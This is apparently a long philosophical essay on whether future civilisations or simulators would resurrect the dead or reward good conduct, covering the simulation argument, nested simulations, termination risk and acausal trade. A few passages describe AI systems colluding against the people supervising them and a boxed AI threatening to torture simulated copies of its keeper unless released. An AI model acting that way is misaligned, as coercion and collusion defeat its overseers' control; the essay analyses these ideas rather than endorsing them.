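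Even if there are moral truths, and successors will find them and act on them, we would need to know what those truths imply to predict that our successors will resurrect us. Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be the person who died, and about whether a successor should prefer reviving the dead to creating new people. Successors might conclude that they owe the dead another life, or that recreating people without their consent is wrong. If they reach their conclusion through a discovery that we have not made, Popper's argument implies that we cannot predict it, even if we trust them to do the right thing.

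### Lincoln Cannon's New God Argument

Another approach is to ask which civilisations will last, whatever intelligent minds in general may want. Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members hope that technology will help people become like God. In *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, Cannon (2015) agrees with Bostrom that advanced minds could have goals incompatible with ours, and warns against carelessly assuming otherwise. But he thinks some goals tend to eliminate the minds that hold them. For instance, a mind with an urgent desire to annihilate its surroundings might not stay intelligent for long.

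He and Joseph West first formulated the New God Argument in 2008. The first half of the current text, Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, runs as follows:

1. We will probably not become extinct before evolving into a superhuman civilisation (the Courage Assumption).
2. Either we will probably become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilisation we will probably centralise power, or superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are (the Alignment Assumption).
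3. As a superhuman civilisation, we will probably decentralise power (the Decentralisation Assumption).
4. Therefore, superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are.

The second half has the same form. Cannon combines a generalised version of Bostrom's simulation argument with the assumption that we will probably create many worlds that emulate our own history, and concludes that a superhuman civilisation probably created our world. He thinks a creator more compassionate than we are may qualify as God.

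Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, examined an earlier version of the argument and found its logic correct as long as "probably" means a probability above 50 per cent. In a survey he cites, most respondents took the word to mean 75 to 80 per cent, but answers ranged from 45 to 85 per cent. If it meant 45 per cent, an event and its opposite could both be probable, and the argument would fail.

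Uncertainty builds up across the steps of a prediction, even when each step is likely. Suppose we have a 75 per cent chance of becoming superhuman, a 75 per cent chance of then decentralising power, and a 75 per cent chance of being more compassionate if we do. The chance of all three is about 42 per cent. Cannon's conclusion is only about what superhuman civilisations would be like if they existed, so it avoids the first uncertainty. The other two still reduce its support to about 56 per cent.

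Cannon says that we may have practical or moral reasons to trust the Courage Assumption, and even to make it true, but he doesn't claim to prove it. This is a sensible attitude to one's own future. A runner who trusts that she will finish a marathon has a reason to train for it, but her trust isn't evidence that she has already trained, or that other runners have. Similarly, our hopes may give us a reason to become more compassionate, but they aren't evidence that any other civilisation has done so, or that such a civilisation created our world.

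The Alignment Assumption is the most important premise for predicting successors' motives. Cannon defends it by arguing that superhuman decentralisation would depend on cooperation to an extent "practically indistinguishable from compassion". Earlier versions of the argument were about weapons. If the power to destroy grows faster than the power to defend, and more and more people hold it, a civilisation will eventually destroy itself unless its members become more compassionate. Any old civilisation would therefore be compassionate.

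A simple calculation gives this argument some force. Suppose a billion people each have the means to destroy their civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so in any year. The risk of destruction is then about 1 in 1,000 a year. The civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. To survive for long, it must make such attacks even rarer than this or find a way to withstand them.

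### Restraint among rivals

The calculation includes the chance that someone will attack, but not the reason most people don't. Fear can produce the same restraint as compassion. The threat of retaliation can deter an attacker who gives no weight to the victim's welfare, just as the threat of punishment can deter a cruel host. During the Cold War, each superpower showed the most restraint towards the rival that could destroy it. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war for more than forty years, while American forces fought in Vietnam and Soviet forces in Afghanistan, in wars that did enormous harm to the people living there.

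Cannon could answer that fear will not restrain people who are willing to die or who expect to escape detection. A billion people will include some of both. A civilisation that gave everyone such weapons would need something more reliable than deterrence. But it could survive without compassion by watching everybody, by spreading out so widely that no attack could reach all of it, or by altering its members' minds so that they never wanted to attack.

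Compassion could also be a reason to attack. Someone horrified by a neighbour's treatment of emulations might threaten to destroy everything unless it stopped. The neighbour might give in, which would benefit the emulations. But a civilisation whose members often made such threats, and meant them, would be unlikely to last. The civilisations that survive might therefore tend to be those whose members care more about peace with their neighbours than about how those neighbours treat emulations.

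Wójtowicz asks whom the superhuman civilisation is supposed to feel compassion for, since Cannon's premises don't specify whether it is other superhumans, animals or artificial minds. For emulations and the dead, who receives compassion matters more than how much there is in total. An emulation has no weapons, so a civilisation does not endanger itself by mistreating one. Power could be decentralised among the civilisation's members while each had complete control over the emulations on their own computers.

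Cannon recognises that the argument depends on how power is distributed. *New God Argument Version 3.2* (Cannon 2015) added the word "decentralized" to the premise about destructive capacity, and version 4.0 lists rule by a "singleton", a single power with no serious rivals, as one way compassion might fail to develop. Tipler's theory needs a reason to expect its collective mind to be kind, but that mind is a singleton, so Cannon's argument does not provide one.

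Cannon's *Compassion Argument*, a list of his articles on the subject, describes Joshua Fox's distinction between instrumental and axiomatic benevolence, which roughly correspond to altruistic conduct and an altruistic motive. Fox holds that superintelligence guarantees neither, and Cannon responds by asking whether a superintelligence without benevolence could persist. But to persist, it needs at most instrumental benevolence towards those who could end it. Bostrom warns that an agent which cooperates only because this serves its goals will stop as soon as it expects to do better by other means.

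### Whether suffering is evidence that we are not simulated

If beings more compassionate than we are created our world, as Cannon argues, their compassion is hard to reconcile with earthquakes and fatal childhood diseases. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, also expects advanced civilisations to be kind, but he takes the world's suffering as evidence that nobody is simulating it.

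His argument adapts the traditional problem of evil, which asks why a good God with unlimited power and knowledge would allow suffering. A host would have almost unlimited power and knowledge within its own simulation, so we can ask the same question about it. Facal concentrates on suffering that no human being caused, such as the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed about 12,000 people. Earlier philosophers had used simulation to defend God, by suggesting that such disasters might be the fault of simulators with free will. Facal starts from the suffering instead, because we are much surer that it exists than that we live in a simulation. He reasons as follows:

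1. Only cooperative civilisations can create simulations of whole worlds.
2. Such civilisations will be benevolent, and their moral circle will most likely have expanded to include conscious simulated beings.
3. Benevolent simulators will most likely not inflict widespread suffering on them.
4. Our world contains widespread suffering, so we probably do not live in a simulation.

A group's moral circle is the set of beings whose welfare it thinks matters. To support the second premise, Facal argues that a cooperative species must evolve some concern for its partners, and that this concern spreads as its groups grow and divide. He also cites the historical decline in war deaths and murders relative to population, the abolition of slavery and torture in many countries, women gaining the vote, and campaigns for the humane treatment of animals. He admits there are setbacks, but thinks the trend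 would probably hold for any cooperative civilisation.

The evolutionary part of this case explains concern for partners, which is not in dispute. The claim that concern extends to beings who are not partners depends mainly on the history of one species, which is hard to interpret. Many of the people brought into the moral circle, such as workers and women, could also strike, protest or withdraw their labour. Their gains may reflect this bargaining power as well as greater concern from others.

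Animals are a better test, because they can't bargain. Concern for them has grown since the nineteenth century, but people have also learned to produce meat cheaply, and now kill tens of billions of land animals a year, many after a life in close confinement. If simulations become easy to run, the number of victims could similarly grow faster than concern for them. Concern for the dead may even have declined. Many societies used to make regular offerings to their ancestors and ask for their advice, which few people in modern secular societies do.

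Facal says he can't calculate how much his argument lowers the probability that we are simulated, but figures he quotes from the philosopher David Chalmers can illustrate the effect. If one in ten unsimulated populations creates a thousand simulated ones of equal size, there are a hundred simulated populations for every unsimulated one. If every unsimulated population suffers roughly as we do, and some simulators refuse to create any world with that much suffering, the chance that we are simulated depends on how many refuse.

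| Simulators who refuse | Simulated worlds like ours per unsimulated world | Chance that ours is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 99% | 1 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9% |

Suffering can therefore make a large difference, but only if nearly all simulators, not just most, are kind. The few who aren't could also create more worlds than everyone else, which would raise the probability again.

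Facal considers several reasons why a simulated world might contain suffering. One is that the hosts might have set the starting conditions and then left the simulation to run. He replies that moral hosts would make it stop automatically if the suffering became unbearable, although he grants that our world may not have reached their limit.

A single cruel person might have created our world without the rest of the civilisation's approval. Facal thinks this unlikely, because one person would lack the resources to simulate a universe. But earlier in the same paper he defends the simulation hypothesis by suggesting that hosts could save computing power by simulating distant regions only when somebody looks at them. If a civilisation could use that shortcut, so could a cruel individual. Bostrom estimates that a tiny fraction of a planet-sized computer's power would be enough. One person might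 easily have access to that much.

Simulators might also think that our suffering serves a greater good, for example if they learned from it how to prevent a pandemic in their own world. Facal answers that they could have used simulated people who were not conscious. This reply is hard to reconcile with his defence of simulated consciousness, which relies on the view that a mind is conscious because of how it is organised. On that view, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce our mental organisation would be conscious. Simulators could avoid creating conscious people only if they could learn what they wanted to know from a cruder simulation.

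He replies more generally that all such explanations add details to the simulation hypothesis, and that each added detail makes it less likely. This is true of any single explanation, but someone who thinks we may be simulated doesn't have to choose just one and can add their probabilities together. If cruelty, neglect, research and entertainment each accounted for a separate 10 per cent of simulated worlds, 40 per cent of simulated worlds might contain suffering like ours.

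Our successors might also run simulations to resurrect the dead. Deutsch describes what may be the simplest way to do this with unlimited computing power. They would simulate the whole history of the universe, trying every possible starting state if they didn't know the right one. When intelligent beings appeared, the successors could move them into a better world. If we are living in such a simulation, our suffering might be part of the process of resurrecting us.

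However, Facal's third premise is also a reason for kind successors not to use this method. Conscious beings would suffer every plague and earthquake again, and simulating all the alternative histories would add disasters that never happened. Successors might believe that endless happiness afterwards would make up for this. If they did not, they would do less harm by reconstructing people from surviving traces. Where no traces survived, kindness might lead them not to bring people back.

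## Nested simulations and the hope of being treated as one treats others

A civilisation that runs simulations may itself be living in one, and it might hope that whoever runs that simulation will treat it as it treats the people it simulates. Even a civilisation that cares nothing for the people it simulates could therefore have a selfish reason to be kind to them. To predict this motive, we need only assume that the civilisation cares what happens to itself, a much safer guess than that it is compassionate.

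### Bostrom's three options

Bostrom's 2003 paper explains why a civilisation might suspect that it is simulated. He argues that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors.
2. Almost none of the civilisations that could run many such simulations choose to do so.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

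The argument rests mostly on counting simulated and unsimulated people. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that become able to simulate their ancestors, *g* the fraction of those that want to, and *N* the average number of histories that each willing civilisation runs. There are then *fgN* simulated histories for every history in basement reality. If each history contains about the same number of people, the simulated share of all people is *fgN*/(*fgN* + 1).

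Suppose only 1 per cent of civilisations get that far, 1 per cent of those are willing, and each willing one runs a million histories. Then *fgN* is 100, and 99 per cent of people with lives like ours are simulated. Future computers could make *N* enormous, so the share of people who are simulated can stay low only if *f* or *g* is extremely close to zero, which would make the first or second statement true.

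Bostrom assumes that a computer can be conscious if it runs the right processes, and that people who can't tell whether they are simulated should match their confidence that they are to the share of people who are. He does not claim that the third statement is true. The philosopher Preston Greene writes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that Bostrom suggests dividing our confidence among the three statements, which gives about a one-in-three chance that we are simulated.

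Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that even a small chance of many simulations can make it likely that we are simulated. Suppose that if we are in basement reality, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. We could then be unsimulated people in a world without simulations, unsimulated people in a world with them, or simulated people, with weights of 9, 1 and 100 respectively. The chance that we are simulated is therefore 100/110, or about 91 per cent.

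### A reason to behave well at every level

Near the end of his paper, Bostrom considers what would follow if simulated civilisations ran simulations of their own. Reality would then have many levels, and nobody could be sure of living in the basement, the level that isn't simulated. Everybody would have to consider that whoever was simulating them might reward or punish them, perhaps by moral standards, and might give them an afterlife. Even the civilisation in the basement would have this reason to behave well. That would strengthen everyone else's reason, because those simulating them would be more likely to care about good behaviour.

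Bostrom calls this a "truly virtuous circle" and suggests that it might produce "a kind of universal ethical imperative" that it would be in everybody's interest to obey. This is speculation, and he does not try to show that hosts would reward good conduct.

The circle depends on nobody knowing which level is the basement. A civilisation that knew it was in the basement would have no host to please. If the people it simulated knew this too, they would expect nothing in return for good behaviour, and the same reasoning would apply at each further level in turn. A known last round removes the reason to cooperate in a repeated game in the same way, but Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris explain in *Time Flies* that cooperation can survive if the players don't know which round is the last.

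Greene gives a good reason to think that the uncertainty would last. A host could program its simulation to produce any observation, so no experiment could prove that we are in basement reality. But even without proof, a civilisation could stop trying to please a host if it thought a host was too unlikely to justify the effort.

### Building an afterlife in the hope of having one

*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2015, proposes a way for a civilisation to act on this hope. Our descendants would create many simulations of worlds much like ours. The people in them would live and appear to die as we do, then wake in a long, pleasant afterlife elsewhere in the same simulation. According to the essay, if we are heading towards creating such simulations, we should become more confident that we are already in one and will have such an afterlife.

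The title refers to two cases in which people act for the sake of something already settled. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box, or take both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theorists usually take one box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theorists take both, because nothing they do now can change what is in the closed box. Similarly, Calvinists believe God has already decided whom to save, but may still live devoutly because this is a sign that God has chosen them.

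The plan avoids two of Tipler's difficulties. The simulated people would be new, so nobody would have to recover information about the dead. Each person would also continue from life into the afterlife within one simulation, so there would be less reason to doubt that it was the same person. However, the plan cannot help anyone who lived and died in basement reality.

The essay also has an argument for people who would take both boxes. They know that others would take one, and that many people long to see their dead relatives again. Such people have a motive to create simulations with afterlives, which makes Bostrom's second statement less likely to be true. Somebody with this motive may already have created our world. The argument relies on ordinary evidence about what people want, so a causal decision theorist can accept it. But one commenter warned that if many people want to build heavens,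 some will want to build hells.

The essay's main argument combines two different effects. Creating more simulated people changes the proportions that people use to work out whether they are simulated. Deciding to create them may also be evidence of what our own host decided.

### How more copies change the odds

Suppose there are *N* simulated lives for each original, and nobody can tell which kind they are living. Then *N*/(*N* + 1) of all these lives are simulated. The share is 50 per cent when *N* is 1, 90 per cent when it is 9, and 99.9 per cent when it is 999. If every simulated life leads to a good afterlife, people in this position can be nearly certain of having one when *N* is large.

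*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* suggests using this effect against people who might build hells. It compares creating good simulations to pouring white marbles into an urn so that we are less likely to draw a black one. But a civilisation deciding whether to add marbles has already drawn its own. If it is in basement reality, creating a trillion happy people won't make it one of them. If it is simulated, its afterlife depends on its host, and making more simulations won't change which host it has.

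*Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a LessWrong post by pallas, describes a game in which the number of copies does seem to matter. A player who doesn't know whether she is an original or a copy must press one of two buttons. If the original presses "sim", she gets $10 and a computer creates a thousand copies of her, each facing what looks like the same choice. If she presses "not sim", she gets $9 and the computer creates no copies. A copy gets $2 for pressing "sim" and $1 for pressing "not sim". Each player wants money only for herself, and they all press the same button because they think alike.

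The player gets a dollar more by pressing "sim", whether she is the original or a simulation. But if the original and all the simulations press it, she has only one chance in 1,001 of being the original, so her expected winnings are (10 + 1,000 × 2)/1,001, or about $2.01. If she presses "not sim", she must be the original and will get $9. An evidential decision theorist may therefore prefer "not sim", even though pressing it doesn't increase anyone's winnings.

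One commenter on the post suggested that we commit to creating simulations with afterlives to make our own afterlife more likely, but suspected that something was wrong with the idea. Another compared this to destroying evidence of global warming so that everyone would predict a lower chance of catastrophe. The comparison is a fair criticism of the marble argument, because making copies can leave people less sure of where they are but doesn't move anyone from basement reality into a simulation.

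Thomas argues that running simulations could be evidence that we are not simulated. In one example, the civilisation in basement reality creates 100 simulated worlds, and each of these creates 100 more, which create none. That makes 10,101 worlds, of which 10,100 are simulated. But only 101 of them contain simulations, and one of those is basement reality. A civilisation that discovers it is running simulations should therefore lower its odds of being simulated from 10,100 to 1 to 100 to 1. It would still be fairly sure that it was simulated, but if no simulated world ever ran simulations, the discovery would prove that it was not.

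The LessWrong essay predicts the opposite. In its made-up figures, a person's confidence that she is simulated rises from 20 to 50 per cent when her civilisation starts running its simulations. This increase is justified only if simulated civilisations are more likely than unsimulated ones to reach that point. Hosts might have many reasons to prevent the civilisations they simulate from running simulations of their own.

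### A choice as evidence about one's own host

A civilisation's choice may still be good news about its host. If the host grew out of a civilisation like ours, it may reason as we do. Our decision to build good afterlives would then be evidence that the host had decided the same, just as my cooperating is evidence that a copy of me is cooperating.

Let *p* be our credence that we are simulated, *B* the benefit to us of a good afterlife, and *c* the cost of building afterlives for others. Let *k* be the chance that our host is kind, meaning that it will give us an afterlife, if we don't build. Let *r* be the amount by which this chance is higher if we do. Without building, our expected benefit is *pkB*. With building, it is *p*(*k* + *r*)*B* − *c*. Building is therefore worthwhile when

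*p* · *r* · *B* > *c*.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *B* is 1,000 times *c*. If *r* is 0.01, the expected gain is 5*c*, and we should build. If *r* is 0.001, the gain is only 0.5*c*, and we should not. The expected gain equals *c* when *r* is 0.002, or one in 500.

The size of *r* depends on how closely the host's thinking resembles ours. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, defines a copy of an agent as any physical structure that always makes the same decisions because its decision-making mirrors the agent's. If our host were certain to be a copy, *r* would be 1. If it had a 1 per cent chance of being a copy, and its decision were otherwise unrelated to ours, *r* would be 0.01.

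Even 1 per cent may be too high. The host might be millions of years more advanced than we are. Thomas also points out that if we are simulated, we have no experience of basement reality and little reason to think it resembles our world. The argument is most plausible if our host is simulating its own ancestors, because it would then share at least the outline of our history.

Under causal decision theory, *r* is zero. Our host has already decided what sort of simulation to run, and nothing we build inside it can change that decision. The chance that the host is kind is *k* whether we build or not. We therefore lose *c* by building and gain nothing, however good the afterlife would be.

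This reasoning assumes that the host won't respond to what we do. In Bostrom's speculation, the host could watch us and reward us for treating our own simulations well. Our conduct would then cause the reward, so a causal decision theorist could count the reward like any other effect.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, another online post, describes a different exception. The predictor in Newcomb's problem may need to simulate a person to predict her choice, so she can't be sure she isn't the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. Similarly, a host might simulate us to find out whether civilisations like its own build afterlives, and then act on the answer. But the post assumes that the simulated person wants her real counterpart to get the money, and its writer isn't sure this is reasonable. A simulated civilisation hoping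 for its own afterlife would want the benefit for itself.

### Generations that support one another

People already support others in the hope that someone else will later support them. Economists study such arrangements with overlapping-generations games, in which players take part for a limited time before a new generation replaces them (Kim and Morooka, 2023).

Suppose each generation lives for two periods, and the young can give up 1 unit to provide the old with 3. The old will die before they can give anything back. But everyone follows the rule that the young support the old unless the old broke the rule when they were young. A generation that supports the old gives up 1 and later receives 3, while one that refuses keeps its 1 and gets nothing in old age. Supporting the old is better for the young if they value a unit in old age at more than a third of a unit now.

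Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for games of this kind. If players live long enough and overlap for long enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that benefits them all. They can also reward punishers without rewarding the offender, by delaying the reward until the offender has died.

Such cooperation also occurs in practice. Kandori and Obayashi (2014), in *On the Mechanics of Human Cooperation*, studied a community union that works much like an overlapping-generations game. It had resolved about 3,000 labour disputes, although its members could observe very little of what the others did.

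Successors could try to organise resurrection in the same way, with each generation reviving the one before and relying on the next to revive it. They would need reliable records, because a dead generation could not check whether its successors followed the rule. They also could not count on offenders staying dead, since a later generation might revive them.

With nested simulations, each host could give a good afterlife only to civilisations that give one to the people they simulate. It would follow this rule because it expected its own host to do the same. If every host did this, Bostrom's virtuous circle would work very well, because *r* would be 1 and building would be worthwhile for any civilisation that thought *pB* was greater than *c*. When *B* is 1,000*c*, a chance of being simulated greater than one in a thousand would be enough.

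Building afterlives for simulated people would be only one equilibrium among many. If every host rewarded civilisations for being entertaining, and expected its own host to do the same, every host would have an equally good reason to be entertaining. If every host ignored what its simulated people did, no civilisation would gain by being the only one to build afterlives. Uncertainty about which level is unsimulated can sustain a rule, but we can't infer from it which rule hosts will follow.

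### Whether later generations would keep the promise

Nobody alive today can build these simulations. We could fund research, pass laws or leave instructions, but our descendants would have to build them. Suppose building afterlives would raise the chance of a kind host by 0.01, but descendants keep only one such promise in ten. Making the promise then raises the chance by 0.001, which is too little in the example above unless the promise also requires far fewer resources than building the afterlives.

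Our descendants might also be tempted to restart the system, as in the pension example, where each generation would be better off if it skipped its own payment and the system began with the next. Each generation might even sincerely hope that the next will be more generous, but if they all reason this way, no generation will ever pay.

The afterlife would also need more computing than any other part of the plan. If each simulated year takes the same amount of computing, an 80-year life followed by a million-year afterlife takes about 12,500 times as much as the life alone. Descendants who wanted simulations for research could therefore avoid almost all of that computing by leaving out the afterlife. Similarly, Tomasik thinks most simulations are probably short-lived, because a host can run many short simulations with the computing power that one long simulation needs.

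This also weakens the hope that numbers alone will make an afterlife likely. If hosts collectively spent half their computing power on lives with million-year afterlives and half on lives without them, people without an afterlife would outnumber those with one by about 12,500 to 1.

### What a host might reward instead

Even simulators who watch and reward us may not want us to build afterlives. A commenter on *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* suggested that the way to get an afterlife is to do whatever our simulators would most reward, which for many people might mean being good, interesting or important to the future.

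Suppose 1 per cent of hosts give an afterlife only to civilisations that build afterlives, and 0.9 per cent give one only to civilisations that don't, perhaps to save computing power. The difference is 0.001, so building is not worthwhile when *p* is 0.5 and *B* is 1,000*c*. If the percentages were swapped, building would make an afterlife less likely.

The essay tries to offset small probabilities with an enormous prize, such as an afterlife lasting a trillion lifetimes. If *B* is a trillion times *c* and *p* is 0.5, *r* only has to exceed two in a trillion. But the larger the prize, the more we lose if we are wrong about what hosts reward. We would have to know that hosts who favour building outnumber hosts who oppose it, and we have no evidence about either group.

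A moral host might object to the plan. To be in the same position as us, the simulated people would have to live in a world like ours, with its diseases and disasters. A commenter on *Simulation argument meets decision theory* asked whether it would be cruel to include so much unpleasantness only to make a simulation indistinguishable from our world. The builders could answer that a long and happy afterlife would make up for it. A host that disagreed might punish them for making billions of people suffer to improve their own prospects. Facal's benevolent simulators would refuse to create such a world.

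Tomasik uses similar reasoning about copies to give a reason for helping the people and animals around us. If many copies of us exist in short-lived simulations, they do whatever we do. When we help those around us, they help those around them, so the total benefit may be far greater than it appears. His rough calculation still favours trying to influence the distant future, but by much less than if we ignored the copies. His argument doesn't require the simulators to be kind or our civilisation to build simulations of its own.

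### A civilisation with no host

A civilisation in basement reality that builds afterlives uses resources and gets nothing in return. Building them could still be a sensible gamble, since the civilisation didn't know it was in basement reality. But becoming able to build them may give it considerable evidence about whether it is.

Suppose each civilisation in basement reality simulates 1,000 others, but only one simulated civilisation in 10,000 gets far enough to choose whether to build afterlives. Then for every ten unsimulated civilisations that face the choice, only one simulated civilisation does. A civilisation facing the choice should put its chance of being simulated at about 9 per cent, even though almost all civilisations are simulated. If *r* is 0.01 and *B* is 1,000*c*, building is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10 per cent. Civilisations in basement reality would therefore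 decide not to build, and the people they simulated would have no afterlife.

Hosts could avoid this by letting more of their simulated civilisations reach the choice, without having to let them run any simulations. In pallas's game, the copies can press "sim", but doing so doesn't create anyone. A host could wait until a civilisation tried to switch its simulations on, and then move everyone to the afterlife. The civilisation would still have been unsure whether it was simulated when it made its choice.

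### Hosts that end simulations which start simulating

A host may instead end the simulation and give its inhabitants nothing. Every simulated computer ultimately runs on a computer in basement reality. If each civilisation ran 1,000 simulations, that computer would have to support 1,000 civilisations at the first level, a million at the second and a billion at the third. Greene argues that the simplest way to stop this growth is to terminate the simulation, as programmers already do with a program that is about to use up a computer's resources.

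The host could instead change the simulated laws of physics so that such computers didn't work, or change people's minds so that they never wanted to build them. But a host that was using the simulation to study history would ruin its results by interfering so much. Bostrom himself warned, in the paper that describes the virtuous circle, that if simulating even one very advanced civilisation takes too much computing power, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become one.

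Greene imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who is deciding whether to run a program she has written. The program would run millions of simulations of her past and terminate any in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run it. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is in basement reality and −1 if she is simulated, since she would then cease to exist. Not running it is worth 0. If *t* is the probability that running the program would end her existence, running it has an expected utility of (1 − *t*) − *t*, or 1 − 2*t*, so she should run it only if *t* is below 1/2.

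Under evidential decision theory, her choice depends on how likely termination is if she runs the program. Her simulated selves have the same reasons as she does, so if she runs it, millions of them probably do too, and she is almost certainly one of them. The probability of termination, *t*, is then close to 1, so she should not run it.

Causal decision theory is less helpful to her. The more she expects to run the program, the more likely it seems that she is simulated and that running it will end her, but if she comes to expect that she will refrain, it seems more likely that she is in basement reality and could run it safely. Greene says some causal decision theorists would conclude that their theory gives her no settled advice.

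We can add this danger to the earlier model. Let *s* be the chance that our host, if we have one, would end our simulation because we had built our own, and let *L* be what we would lose. Building is then worthwhile only if *prB* > *c* + *psL*. Suppose again that *p* is 0.5, *r* is 0.01 and *B* is 1,000*c*, and that *L* is also 1,000*c*. The expected benefit is 5*c*, and subtracting *c* for building leaves 4*c* to offset the expected loss from termination. Building is therefore a mistake if *s* is above 0.8 per cent. A causal decision theorist has even less reason to build, because building could cause termination but not a host's existing kindness.

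Greene would probably think even 0.8 per cent far too high. He holds that running an experiment is irrational unless the chance that it will destroy us is exceedingly small. He compares the decision to the safety checks on the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. He argues that if physicists had found even a 0.001 per cent chance that it would cause a giant implosion, only extreme benefits could have justified going ahead.

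Someone who believes in kind hosts could reply that termination might be the beginning of the afterlife. Greene answers that moral beliefs already differ so widely that we can't predict what far more advanced beings would think they owed us. He compares the hope to "speculative theology". He also points out that a host studying what might have changed history would need to run a vast number of simulations. A host trying to find out what caused the First World War, for example, might create far more people than one who only wanted to watch it, and would have no research reason to keep them after the simulation ended.

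If almost every civilisation that could simulate its ancestors chose not to for fear of termination, Bostrom's second statement would be true. If few enough civilisations ran such simulations anyway, we would probably be in basement reality, with no host to end our world or give us an afterlife.

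## Bargains between civilisations that never meet

If the universe is large enough, it probably contains other civilisations so distant that no signal will ever pass between them and us. Several writers argue that such civilisations could still trade, each doing what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. They call this acausal trade, because neither side's act causes the other's. If it works, even a successor that has no host and controls everything within its reach might have a selfish reason to serve values other than its own.

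### A trade without contact

Suppose the beetle-cataloguer described earlier controls one universe, and a composer that cares only about music controls another. Each wants more of what it values to exist in any universe. The cataloguer's universe has few beetles left to catalogue, so spending another unit of resources on them is worth only 1 to the cataloguer, while spending it on music would be worth 10 to the composer. Conversely, the composer's universe is short of what music needs but full of uncatalogued beetles.

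If each serves the other, both get 10 instead of 1. But an agent that serves itself while the other serves it gets 11, and one that serves a selfish partner gets nothing. The two agents therefore face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and neither will ever find out what the other did.

The trade has four requirements:

- Each agent must be able to work out that the other exists, what it wants and how it makes decisions.
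- Each must let its own act depend on what it predicts. If the composer would catalogue beetles regardless, the cataloguer would have no reason to write music.
- Each must be able to offer something that the other can't get as cheaply for itself.
- Each must care about what happens in places it will never see.

The agents also need the right decision theory, because causal decision theorists have no reason to keep such a bargain. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that others would therefore be foolish to cooperate with them. Agents with a common ancestor don't have to rely on reasoning alike, since the ancestor would want them all to commit to helping one another. A civilisation could arrange this before spreading so far that its colonies lose contact, but strangers in separate universes could not.

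### How two agents can predict each other

Mutual prediction seems to lead to an endless regress. If the cataloguer simulates the composer to predict what it will do, the simulated composer will simulate the cataloguer, and so on. Game theorists study this problem by imagining that players submit computer programs to play for them, and that each program can read the other's code.

The simplest solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls this arrangement extremely fragile, because if two people write slightly different versions of the program, the two versions will defect against each other. The paper builds on a sturdier program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. If the probability is 1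 per cent, two such programs will run a chain of about a hundred simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, and each earlier program copies the one after it, so they all cooperate.

A program can also search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each must prove that the other will find a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory behind such programs into a form that a computer can check.

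Civilisations that never meet can't read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also ran prisoner's dilemma experiments in which each program had only partial information about its opponent, and found that more information led to more cooperation. With no information, the players were back in the ordinary dilemma, where defecting is always better. A civilisation that has to deduce its trading partners from the laws of physics may not be much better off.

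The same researchers call the cooperation they study "collusion" because they worry that AI systems will work together against the people supervising them. Successors who can read one another's minds might likewise cooperate at their predecessors' expense.

### Alexander's argument for a God-like superintelligence

The most ambitious argument from acausal trade tries to get from pure self-interest to a moral God who rewards the good. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander published it in *The Hour I First Believed* on 1 April 2018, joking that atheists may speculate about God only on April Fools' Day, when they can say they were kidding. He admits at the end that he still needs to think part of it through. The argument combines five ideas.

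The first is acausal trade, which Alexander illustrates with two prisoners who each have a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can negotiate with the simulation and know that the real prisoner will keep the bargain.

He then introduces the "values handshake". Suppose an AI that wants paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks, and both calculate that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the destruction of fighting by merging into a single AI that gives paperclips 60 per cent of the weight and thumbtacks 40 per cent.

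In the puzzle called counterfactual mugging, God, who predicts perfectly, tells you that he tossed a coin and it landed heads, and he asks you for $5. If it had landed tails, he would have given you $1 million, but only if he had predicted that you would pay the $5 on heads. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, being someone who would pay had an expected value of $499,997.50 (half of $1 million minus half of $5). Alexander suggests that the strong might similarly help the weak because each could have been in the other's position.

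"Simulation capture" is Alexander's name for an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. An AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it is running a million exact copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. The copies would all hear the same threat, so the keeper can't tell whether he is one of them. Alexander thinks a kind superintelligence could use the same ability to rescue people, by copying them at the moment of death and letting the copies continue in a better world.

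Finally, he adopts the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every consistent mathematical structure exists as a universe. A superintelligence could then find its trading partners by calculation, without receiving a signal from them.

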